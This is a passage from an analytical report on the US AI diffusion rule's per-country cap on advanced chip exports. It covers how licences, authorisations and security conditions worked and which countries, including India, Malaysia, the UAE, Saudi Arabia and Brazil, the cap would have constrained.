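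Removing resold chips from the total makes sense if the next owner also needed a licence, since the same chip would otherwise count twice. Because smugglers do not apply for licences, a chip licensed to Malaysia and secretly moved to Shenzhen would have stayed in Malaysia's total, and the dashboard would not have shown that it had left.

Other chips would have been in a country legally without counting towards its cap. These included small orders, purchases under the universal and national authorisations, and chips that private manufacturers imported to build into servers or stored before sending them on. Mexico's server factories, for example, could have handled far more than 49,900 H100s a year without using any of Mexico's cap. The factories had to keep records of the controlled chips that entered and left, and update them at least every six months.

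The cap also excluded chips below the control threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the limits on sales to China, and its TPP of about 2,370 is below the threshold, so a capped country could have bought any number of H20s. The H20 is slow at training, but it has more and faster memory than an H100, so it is well suited to running trained models.

### Foreign chips and rented computing

The cap counted only chips that BIS had the power to license. These included Nvidia's and AMD's chips and most foreign chips made with American technology, but in practice not Chinese-made chips sold by a Chinese company. If Huawei had shipped 100,000 AI processors to Indonesia, they would not have counted toward Indonesia's cap. The cap therefore limited what a country could buy from one group of suppliers, not how much computing power it could hold. This mattered little in January 2025, when China had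 few advanced chips to export.

BIS counted chips toward the cap of the country where they were installed, even if they were rented to users elsewhere. An Emirati company that rented 20,000 H100s in Texas would have used none of the Emirates' cap. If an American company had rented 20,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi from a local owner that bought them under ordinary licences, those chips would have used 40 percent of the cap. The dashboard could have shown a country near its limit even when foreigners were using most of its chips.

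Counting by location was consistent with the aim of keeping the largest clusters on American and allied soil, but it was a poor guide to who had access to computing power. Access matters more if the concern is what a particular government or company can do with that power. In November 2026, in the regulation that repealed the diffusion rule, BIS kept TPP as its unit but applied it to the customer instead of the host country. As Morrison Foerster explain, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in embargoed countries. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

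### One figure for every country

BIS gave every capped country the same allowance, whatever its size. ArentFox Schiff objected to a single figure for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and expected it to be a nightmare to administer. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would have had 0.5 TPP per person, or one H100 for every 29,000 people. The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, would have had 72 TPP per person, or one H100 for every 220 people, which is about 130 times India's allowance per person.

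Comparing allowances per person somewhat overstates the gap, since richer countries use more computing. India's economy is about seven times the size of the Emirates', so the Emirates' allowance was about seven times as large as India's relative to national income.

For training, however, a uniform cap is easier to defend. A cluster of 49,900 H100s can train the same model in the same time whether it is in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai. Dividing the allowance by population would have conflicted with BIS's aim of keeping the largest clusters in exempt countries. The roughly 150 capped countries have a combined population of roughly 5 billion and a combined cap of about 7.5 million H100s. In proportion to population, India would have received about 2.2 million H100s, more than 20 times the size of Musk's cluster, and the Emirates about 17,000.

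BIS used one number for both purposes, so the cap was generous for everyday use in a small country and meagre in a large one. It could instead have dealt with the two purposes separately, by limiting the size of any one cluster and letting a country's total grow with its population.

The uniform cap also favoured regions with many borders. Each capped member of the European Union had its own allowance, so Malta could import as much as Poland. There were 16 such members, not counting Cyprus, which Gibson Dunn lists among the embargoed countries, and together they could import about 800,000 H100s. Singapore is close to data-centre sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. A company that built in all three countries could have drawn on allowances worth 150,000 H100s and connected the sites by fibre, while a company that built three sites in India would have had to share one allowance. The country cap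 had no provision for adding up connected sites across a border, but the 2026 rule applies its threshold of 12 million TPP to the combined computing power that "linked data centers" provide to companies from embargoed countries.

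## Ways to obtain chips beyond the cap, and their conditions

The diffusion rule would have allowed a capped country to end 2027 with far more than 49,900 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the country cap, nor did purchases by companies with a universal or national authorisation to build large data centres. A government could also get a higher cap by giving assurances to the US government.

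### Small orders

The exception for small orders allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS set this limit well below what a developer would need to train a leading model. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, that many chips would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under the exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The allowance renewed every January, so one buyer could have imported about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027, a tenth of the country cap.

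The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. For shipments of about 200 H100s or more, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand, which would have given BIS time to ask questions. For smaller shipments, BIS would have relied on the buyer's certification until after the chips had left. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

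A company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the buyer is the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the chips, so a whole corporate group shared one allowance. This definition works less well for public bodies, because a strict reader could treat all the universities and hospitals a state owns as one buyer with 1,700 H100s a year between them, which the White House probably did not intend.

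The exception allowed owners from exempt countries to have more chips, because they could count the chips against the operator's allowance instead of their own. An American company could thus have owned 1,700 H100s at each of 20 unrelated foreign universities, while an Indian company would have used up its allowance at the first.

BIS also widened an older exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful graphics cards for video games. Sellers could ship any number of these without a licence to any country outside the embargoed group. These cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in large clusters because they have less memory and slower connections.

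### Universal authorisation

In October 2024, three months before the diffusion rule, BIS created a programme for approving foreign data centres. Sellers could ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of applying for individual licences, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The diffusion rule split this programme into universal and national authorisations.

A universal authorisation was open to companies with their headquarters in the United States or another exempt country. It allowed them to build data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries, within these limits:

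- no more than 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power outside the exempt countries
- no more than 7 percent in any one capped country
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The percentages applied to the combined TPP of all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American company with one million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India and up to 250,000 across all capped countries. Using the full 250,000 would have required at least four capped countries. The company would also have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

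The percentage limits would have let a company expand its foreign capacity only if it built much more elsewhere. A company already at its limit in India would have had to add 93 chips in other countries for every seven it added there. This served BIS's aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States and exempt countries better than a fixed number would have. It also favoured the largest cloud companies. A company with 100,000 H100s in total could have put only 7,000 in India, and would have needed more than 700,000 for its 7 percent to match the country cap.

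BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days and promised not to add conditions beyond those it had published. A company with an authorisation had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS kept the right to require a licence or impose further conditions at that stage, even if the company held a universal authorisation.

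### National authorisation

Companies from capped countries could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one named country. BIS limited the total number of chips each company could have in place, and raised that limit over time. The H100 figures in the table are rounded.

| Period | Limit per company and country, in million TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
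| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

From the second quarter of 2025, a single authorised company would have had a larger chip allowance than its whole country had under the cap, but few companies could have afforded to use it. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 320,000 H100s would cost $8 billion to $9.6 billion, and the computing equipment would draw about 450 megawatts.

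BIS expected that several authorised companies might operate in the same country, each with its own limit. A company could also hold authorisations for several countries. An Emirati company with approval to build at home, in Kenya and in Malaysia could have owned 960,000 H100s by 2027. It would have had to apply separately for each country, and BIS could have attached different requirements to each authorisation. BIS set a target for how quickly it would decide applications for universal authorisations, but not for these.

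The regulation also let companies from exempt countries apply for national authorisations, although BIS wrote in the preamble that "certain limitations" would apply, without explaining them. Such a company might have preferred a national authorisation because the percentage limits applied only to companies with universal status. On paper, an American company with 100,000 H100s at home could have built a data centre in India with 300,000. BIS would presumably have refused the application, since this would have defeated the purpose of the percentages.

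It is also unclear whether chips that a company had bought under ordinary licences before it received its authorisation would have moved from the country's total to the company's own. BIS did not say in its answers to exporters. If they had stayed in the country's total, other buyers would have gained nothing from the company's change of status.

### Government assurances

To double its country's cap to about 100,000 H100s, a government had to assure the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House expected these arrangements to align a country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones. BIS did not publish a model agreement or say which promises would earn the full increase.

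The State and Commerce departments could start negotiations, or a company could prompt negotiations by applying for a licence. BIS asked any company seeking a licence that would take a country over its cap to say so in the application and name the foreign officials to contact. A company that needed more chips therefore had a reason to press its own government to negotiate.

The reward, a doubled cap, would have added 790 million TPP over three years, less than a sixth of the 2027 limit for a company with one national authorisation. It would have mattered most to a country with many medium-sized buyers, none of them large enough to justify the cost of becoming an authorised company.

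### One country's total in 2027

Suppose that two companies in a capped country held national authorisations in 2027, and that ordinary licence holders had used up the country cap. The country could then have held:

790 + 2 × 5,064 = 10,918 million TPP

This is about 690,000 H100s, nearly 14 times the cap. If two American cloud companies with universal authorisations had each owned a million H100s and put 7 percent of them in the country, the total would have risen to 830,000. Government assurances could have added another 50,000, and small orders would have added more. BIS did not limit the number of authorisations in a country, so a third authorised company could have brought in up to 320,000 more.

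The rule therefore set no maximum for the computing power in a country. The country cap limited only chips sent under ordinary licences to operators without an authorisation. BIS would still have reviewed each of those orders, but it would not have examined the buyer's ownership, staff and security as closely as an authorised company's.

The cap would hardly have limited a government that wanted many data centres on its soil, provided that BIS approved the companies. It was a much tighter limit for a government that wanted a large cluster free of American supervision. Such a government could have exceeded the cap only through small orders or by giving assurances, however much it was willing to pay. A government content with authorised companies would still have depended on BIS, which could refuse an application or revoke an authorisation, so it could not have planned on 690,000 H100s as it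 could on 49,900.

### Security at the data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions for authorised companies in a supplement to the export regulations. Most applied to both universal and national authorisations. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard that US agencies use for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and a US-accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to protect chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days, and have a plan to stop anyone from seizing the chips.

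BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements for site security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, a delay that GAO also notes. A company that certified it would comply by that date could have received an authorisation and imported chips during 2025. A nationally authorised company could have installed up to 100,000 H100s that year in each country where it had approval, so some large data centres could have gone months without the full protections.

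Stricter requirements applied to the weights of controlled models, the private models above the 10^26 threshold. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had checked for this kind of theft. An 800-gigabyte model could be extracted in six months at about 51 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

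Outside the exempt countries, authorised companies could keep controlled model weights at a data centre that met all these standards only if a company from an exempt country owned or operated it. An Indian company with a national authorisation could have bought 320,000 H100s for a data centre in India, but an American developer could not have installed a controlled model there unless, for example, an American cloud company ran the site. Indian customers could still have used the model over the internet.

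### Chinese equipment and other ties

Authorised companies had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or another embargoed country. They also had to stop depending on equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk, including products from Huawei and ZTE.

It is not clear how far this condition extended beyond the data centre. The application form called for a plan to keep Chinese equipment out of "the data-center environment and supply chain", but the condition itself applied to the company as a whole. The broader reading could have been expensive for telephone companies, which are natural candidates to build data centres and which in many capped countries run mobile networks on Huawei equipment. They might have had to replace their entire networks, whereas under the narrower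 reading they could have built a separate data centre with Western equipment.

The conditions also covered investment and staff. Authorised companies had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American, and report most Chinese stakes in their business. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and had to vet anyone who had worked for a Chinese company more closely. BIS was in effect asking every applicant to do what G42 had done to obtain its licences, but it published the terms in advance.

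### Customers, counts and inspections

Companies applying for a national authorisation had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it or other exceptional circumstances applied. Once authorised, they had to send an updated list twice a year. BIS did not require customer lists from companies with universal authorisations, so the American government would have learned the names of an Emirati cloud company's customers in Abu Dhabi but not those of an American competitor in the same city.

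All authorised companies had to count the chips at each facility twice a year and report any they had lost, moved or sold. They had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect the records and the sites.

BIS drafted these reporting duties carelessly. One provision made the reports due on 15 January and 15 July, while the guidelines made them due on 1 February and 1 August. The guidelines called for a complete count at every facility, but their more detailed wording on installed chips covered only exempt countries. Read literally, that wording would have omitted the data centres BIS most wanted to know about. Since BIS also asked for inventories elsewhere in the regulation, the omission was almost certainly a mistake.

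Applicants for a national authorisation had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested timing signals to nearby secure servers, the method Heim had described. However, applicants had to give only an overview of their ability to carry out such location checks. The regulation did not specify how often companies had to do the checks or whether they had to send BIS the results. BIS would therefore have had to rely mainly on the counts and inspections.

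### Limits on training

Authorised companies could not train a controlled model in a capped country without BIS's permission, nor could they rent computing power to a company from outside the exempt countries to train one. They could adapt an existing controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. They could also run finished models and rent out computing power for that purpose.

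This condition mattered because companies would have had enough chips to break it. At 40 percent of their peak, 320,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. BIS would therefore have had to enforce the limit by watching what companies did with their chips. It would have known how many chips a company had, but would have had little sign of whether the company was training one very large model or running many small ones. However, companies had to keep logs of how customers used their systems, which an inspector could have examined.

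The limit would also have loosened over time. It exempted private models less capable than the best open model, so as open models improved, companies could have trained larger private models in capped countries. The conditions also did not prevent a company from publishing a model's weights, so a developer that planned to publish could have argued that the limit did not apply to it. BIS did not explain how it would have treated such a developer during training.

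If a company broke the conditions, BIS could have revoked its authorisation in one country or worldwide, refused it further chips, and pursued other legal penalties. None of these would have removed chips already in place. They would have been most effective at deterring companies that expected to keep buying, as most cloud companies would have while each new generation of chips was much faster than the last.

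### Agreements between governments

Two passages in the regulation differ on whether a national authorisation also required an agreement between governments. Under section 748.15, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where a company wanted to build. Under paragraph 12 of the guidelines, a company in a capped country was eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its government and the United States.

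The passages can be partly reconciled. Paragraph 12 concerned companies in capped countries, while section 748.15 covered all applicants, including those from exempt countries. On this reading, an Indian company needed an agreement, and BIS could decide whether to seek one for a French company building in India. Export Compliance Daily reported that under the earlier programme the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe, which supports this reading. However, the White House listed national authorisations and agreements between governments as separate mechanisms, and promised governments that signed such agreements only a higher cap.

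The stricter reading is better because paragraph 12 stated a condition of eligibility, and the word "may" does not remove it. In some cases, this reading still leaves unclear which government was meant. For an Emirati company that wanted to build in Kenya, section 748.15 referred to Kenya's government, but "their government" in paragraph 12 more naturally meant the Emirati government. BIS might have wanted agreements with both.

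The answer would have affected how much a government lost by refusing to sign an agreement. If an agreement only doubled the cap, the government would have lost the chance of about 50,000 more H100s. If national authorisations also depended on it, refusal would have shut the country's companies out of 320,000 H100s each by 2027. Either government could also have ended the agreement later. BIS could then have revoked the national authorisations that depended on it and stopped companies with universal authorisations from operating in the country.

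### Use before the withdrawal

It is unclear whether any government gave assurances, or BIS authorised any company, under the diffusion rule before its withdrawal in May 2025. Companies could apply for authorisation as soon as BIS published the rule, before the compliance date. BIS's statement in the 2026 rule that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" therefore does not settle the question.

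When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given assurances was empty. BIS was to name authorised companies in a separate list, but they could use their authorisation letters before BIS updated the list, so an unlisted company could still be authorised.

Large deliveries under the new authorisations are unlikely to have happened before the withdrawal. If a company had received a universal authorisation on the day the rule took effect and immediately notified BIS of a new location, the 180 days would have run until 12 July, two months after the withdrawal. Sites named in its original application could have received chips sooner. A national authorisation involved a review by several departments and probably an agreement between governments, which would have been hard to complete in four months, particularly during a change of administration.

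The conditions remained in the regulations after the US government announced the withdrawal. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, still included them in August 2026. By then the government was negotiating chip sales to the Gulf states through separate agreements.

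## Which countries the cap would have held back

Most capped countries would probably have stayed well below the cap of 49,900 H100 equivalents through 2027. India was on course to reach it, while companies in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil planned data centres that could hold many times that number. Whether the cap would have stopped these data centres depends largely on who would have owned the chips. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) pointed out, a country could get round its cap by hosting American cloud companies with universal authorisations.

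### From gigawatts to chips

Companies usually give the size of a planned data centre in megawatts or gigawatts and seldom disclose how many chips it will hold. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, one gigawatt of computing equipment could run about 714,000 H100s, or 14 times the cap. One gigawatt of GB300s would come to 1.9 million H100 equivalents. The world average in January 2026 was between the two, at about 1.5 million per gigawatt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips then came to more than 15 million H100 equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts.

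The table uses the lowest of these rates for data centres. That rate probably understates what a site built in 2026 or 2027 could hold, though some of the announced power will go to cooling and ordinary servers.

| Country and project | Chips or power | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the cap | Status | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, ASPIRE 2A | 352 A100s | 110 | under 0.01 | Installed | Public |
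| Poland, Helios | 440 GH200s | 440 | 0.01 | Installed | Public |
| Israel, Israel-1 | 2,048 H100s | 2,000 | 0.04 | Installed | Nvidia |
| Switzerland, Alps | 10,752 GH200s | 10,800 | 0.2 | Installed | Public |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 mixed chips | 40,000–50,000 | 0.8–1 | Partly installed | Local companies |
| India, Yotta | 20,000 Nvidia chips | 45,000–76,000 | 0.9–1.5 | Announced | Local company |
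| India, Reliance | 1 GW | 710,000 | 14 | Announced | Local company |
| Malaysia, AI-ready sites by 2027 | 1.7 GW | 1.2 million | 24 | Projected in 2025 | Mostly foreign tenants |
| UAE, first part of Stargate | 200 MW | 140,000 | 3 | Ordered | State-backed, with US partners |
| UAE, whole campus | 5 GW | 3.6 million | 72 | Announced | State-backed, with US partners |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | 6 GW | 4.3 million | 86 | Announced | State-backed |
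| Brazil, AI City | 4.75 GW | 3.4 million | 68 | Announced | Local developer |

### Countries far below the cap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. All other countries, including exempt ones such as Germany and Japan, hosted the remaining 10 percent. If the same shares applied to the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026, the countries outside the United States and China had about 1.5 million. The caps for the 152 countries add up to five times that amount, a wide gap even though the study's data are incomplete and the calculation is rough.

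Public supercomputers also suggest how generous the cap was for an ordinary country. Switzerland's Alps has 10,752 GH200s, each with the same TPP as an H100, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536, so a capped country could have bought two machines of that size. Poland's Helios and Singapore's ASPIRE 2A are much smaller, and Israel-1 belongs to Nvidia, an American company. The machines in Switzerland, Poland, Singapore and Israel, all capped countries, were running before 2025 and would not have counted towards the caps.

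But these are single computers, and companies may own more chips in the same countries. Private demand can also grow quickly. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a cluster of 13,800 chips, which the French AI developer Mistral brought into service in June 2026, among the first large GB300 systems. At the GB300's TPP, the cluster equals about 52,000 H100s, more than Poland's entire three-year allowance. A Polish company would have needed a national authorisation to match it.

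Singapore is the hardest of the four to classify. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use, and in 2024 it promised another 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Harithas expected the power shortage to keep growth modest. But filling the cap with H100s would take only about 88 megawatts, including cooling, and filling it with GB300s about 33. Local companies could have reached the cap with a small part of the new capacity. If American cloud companies had taken that capacity instead, the cap would hardly have mattered.

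### India

Under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, private companies bid to supply chips and rent them at subsidised rates to startups and researchers. Companies had offered 34,333 chips by May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a government press release. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that only about 17,300 were installed by the middle of the year.

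*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) reported a total of 38,231 GPUs by March 2026. This is almost exactly the earlier 34,333 plus the 3,850 from a third bidding round, so it looks like a running total of offers rather than a count of working machines.

The chips also vary widely in performance. The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). In the second, the government chose the data-centre company Yotta to supply 8,192 B200s. The third included 1,300 H100s, 800 H200s and 1,050 of Google's own AI chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Together these are equivalent to about 36,000 H100s. The programme's other 12,500 chips range from AMD models faster than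 an H100 to Nvidia models with a small fraction of an H100's performance, so the whole programme is probably equivalent to between 40,000 and 50,000 H100s.

That is close to the entire cap, but some of the chips would not have counted towards it because they were in small orders. Jio Platforms, for example, was buying 752 H200s and 268 AMD MI300Xs, or about 1,100 H100 equivalents. It could have imported them without a licence if the rest of its parent group, Reliance, bought fewer than 600 H100 equivalents that year. Yotta's 8,192 B200s were too many to qualify and would have taken up 37 percent of India's cap.

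Yotta has since said it will spend more than $2 billion on over 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). That is about 45,000 H100 equivalents if the chips perform like B200s, or about 76,000 if they perform like GB300s. Patel, Nishball and Xie had warned in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that one cloud company with 13,000 GB300s could use up a country's cap, and Yotta's plans support this warning. Nvidia is to run its own cloud service inside the cluster, but the chips would still have counted against India's allowance.

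India would therefore very likely have reached its cap before 2028 unless Yotta had obtained a national authorisation. With that authorisation, Yotta's plans would have fitted easily within the company limit of 320,000.

Reliance's plans would have exceeded the cap. In October 2024 Nvidia agreed to supply chips for the company's 1-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar, according to Business Standard. That site alone could hold more than twice what one authorised company could have owned in India. Harithas reported in early 2025 that Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, had recently announced a 3-gigawatt campus there. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro has announced another gigawatt-scale site in a joint venture with Nvidia.

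It is less clear that India would have missed the extra chips at first. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in the country, and the government was preparing to let suppliers sell computing time abroad. Two months earlier, it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 38,231 chips in the government's programme could supply that in ten days. The figure probably leaves out the largest users, because the 4,096 H100s that Yotta received in May 2025 for Sarvam, a startup building models for Indian languages, would alone use that many hours in just over three months. Founders were also complaining in November that chips were hard to get. If the subsidised chips were the wrong type or hard to apply for, they could have sat idle while commercial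 buyers went short, but the reports don't show whether that happened.

### Malaysia

Harithas, using data from SemiAnalysis, expected the cap to hit Malaysia hardest. He projected that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, and that it would become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity, about 1.7 gigawatts or 1.2 million H100 equivalents, would be suited to the newest Nvidia chips.

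American cloud companies could have filled much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 10.7 million H100 equivalents. Under universal authorisations, they could have placed up to 7 percent of that in any one capped country. That is roughly 745,000 H100 equivalents, or 15 times Malaysia's cap.

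The cap left some companies less room than others, though. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would bring it to its 7 percent limit and that Oracle's would take it far over. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in the country. MIDF Research, a Malaysian firm quoted by TechNode Global, was less concerned. It expected Google to obtain an authorisation without trouble and thought the amount allowed under the 7 percent limit would grow as the companies built more at home. The companies' holdings have grown since then, which supports MIDF's view.

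The cap would have been much tighter for Malaysian owners and their Chinese tenants. The conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia. If two-thirds of that went on chips at H100 prices, it would buy about 100,000, twice the country's allowance of 49,900. ByteDance's expected 628 megawatts could power about 450,000 H100s. ByteDance could not have expected licences for its own chips, and a Malaysian landlord buying chips to rent to it would have had to share the allowance with everyone else in the country. ByteDance could still have rented chips from an American company.

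By June 2026 Malaysia's main data-centre builders were working mostly for large cloud companies from outside China, according to Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm*. The article mentions a site at Port Dickson with room for 500 to 700 megawatts and land that Microsoft had bought in Johor. Much of this could have gone ahead under the diffusion rule. Chinascope, citing a Taiwanese news site, describes a major slowdown caused by shortages of power and water as well as by chip controls. The forecast of 3.5 gigawatts in 2027 may therefore prove too high, even though no cap was ever enforced.

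Import figures are a poor guide to how many chips Malaysia has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese records of $3.8 billion in servers imported from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with Malaysian records of only $0.6 billion exported to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be about 70,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on how much of the price was for the rest of the server. These chips, more than a country's entire cap, would appear in Malaysia's imports but not in its data centres.

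### The Gulf states and Brazil

In early 2025, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had fairly small confirmed plans. Harithas counted 406 megawatts across 13 campuses for G42 and its data-centre company Khazna. He added that the two countries had far larger longer-term ambitions, and he was proved right within months. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt.

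Construction has been slower. The first 200 megawatts of the opening phase, called Stargate UAE, were due in 2026, but in late October they were still only "expected", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, said the Emirates was also revising its plans for the campus because of Iranian attacks, which had damaged Amazon data centres in the country. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

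Running H100s, those 200 megawatts would have held about three times the Emirates' cap. With GB300s, they could hold about 380,000 H100 equivalents, more than G42 could have owned at home in 2027 under a national authorisation. A full gigawatt of GB300s would have been nearly six times that authorisation's limit. Under the diffusion rule, G42 could have built its first site only by leaving part of it to American owners or using less efficient chips. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that the licences Washington approved for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 GB300s each, which is 2.7 times the cap for one country.

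Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That money would pay for chips and servers equal to one or two times the cap, while the full plan would require at least 86 times the cap. Google was separately considering 3 gigawatts in the kingdom when Harithas wrote, and its chips would have fallen outside the cap.

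Brazil had the largest proposal of early 2025, Scala Data Centers' AI City, with 4.75 gigawatts and a projected cost of more than $90 billion. Harithas thought the rule would significantly undercut it. But the site's attraction was an existing 3-gigawatt substation with unused wind and water power nearby, and Scala still needed tenants who could afford to fill it. The most likely tenants were American cloud companies, which the 7 percent limit would have constrained more than the cap would. Patel and colleagues expected those companies to become somewhat less interested in such sites, which seems a better description of the risk than Harithas's.

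Announcements this large are weak evidence, in any country, of how many chips will be installed. Air Street Press tracked about 2.1 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips (the family that includes the GB300) worldwide in June 2026. Under 5 percent were in service, and about 80 percent had only been announced. Even so, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could have passed the cap with a small fraction of the chips they announced. For Brazil, the cap would have mattered only if someone other than an American company had paid for the chips.

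### Buyers that would have gained

The diffusion rule would have made chips easier to buy in some capped countries. Buyers in the Gulf states and Central Asia already needed a licence for every controlled chip, while those in Malaysia, India and Singapore generally did not. Under the rule, a university in Kazakhstan could have imported 500 H100s with a certificate and advance notice to BIS. A Saudi company that wanted 10,000 would still have needed a licence, but it could have expected approval until Saudi Arabia's allowance ran out.

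Such buyers could get chips without a licence only on small orders, not up to the country cap, as Patel and colleagues wrote and Harithas repeated. On larger orders the main gain was predictability, which mattered a good deal after G42's months of negotiation. Predictability would have helped medium-sized buyers most, since the Gulf's largest companies wanted far more chips than the cap allowed and would have had to negotiate anyway. The Emirates later got better terms than the rule offered. In July 2026 BIS exempted the government, G42 and American companies operating there from chip licence requirements, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

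Some exempt countries also stood to gain projects that capped countries lost. Harithas expected Australia to benefit most because it had plenty of energy and about 3 gigawatts of planned data center capacity. Nine of the 18 exempt countries had plans for more than a gigawatt, compared with four capped countries. The rule was withdrawn before companies had to move projects, so his forecast was never tested.

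### Demand after DeepSeek

The Diplomat argued in early 2025 that the cap would not hold anyone back, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model on a little over 2,000 chips and a capped country could have 50,000. This was reasonable for training alone. Sarvam was to work with about 6,700 H100s, 13 percent of India's cap. But cheaper training did not reduce the demand for chips, and one Indian company now plans to buy ten times as many as DeepSeek used.

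Patel and colleagues also misjudged demand. They doubted that Western buyers would make up for Nvidia's lost sales to China, because H100 prices were falling sharply. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $96 billion by July 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that even six-year-old chips were fully in use and becoming more expensive to rent. By August, Nvidia said supply was limiting its growth. In 2026, a buyer in a capped country would have had to compete with the largest American companies for scarce chips, whether or not its government had any allowance left.

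## How capped governments responded

Some of the loudest protests against the diffusion rule came from European governments whose countries were far below the cap. They objected mainly to ranking below other American allies, and Poland complained that Washington had not consulted it. India had more reason to object to the cap itself, because it was on course to use up its allowance. Its officials said little in public and raised the matter in wider talks with the United States. Governments could also wait, because Biden would leave office within a week and exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

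### The division of the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on the day BIS released the rule. In a joint statement, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that letting the EU buy chips without limits would also serve American economic and security interests, and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and looked forward to discussing the matter with the next one.

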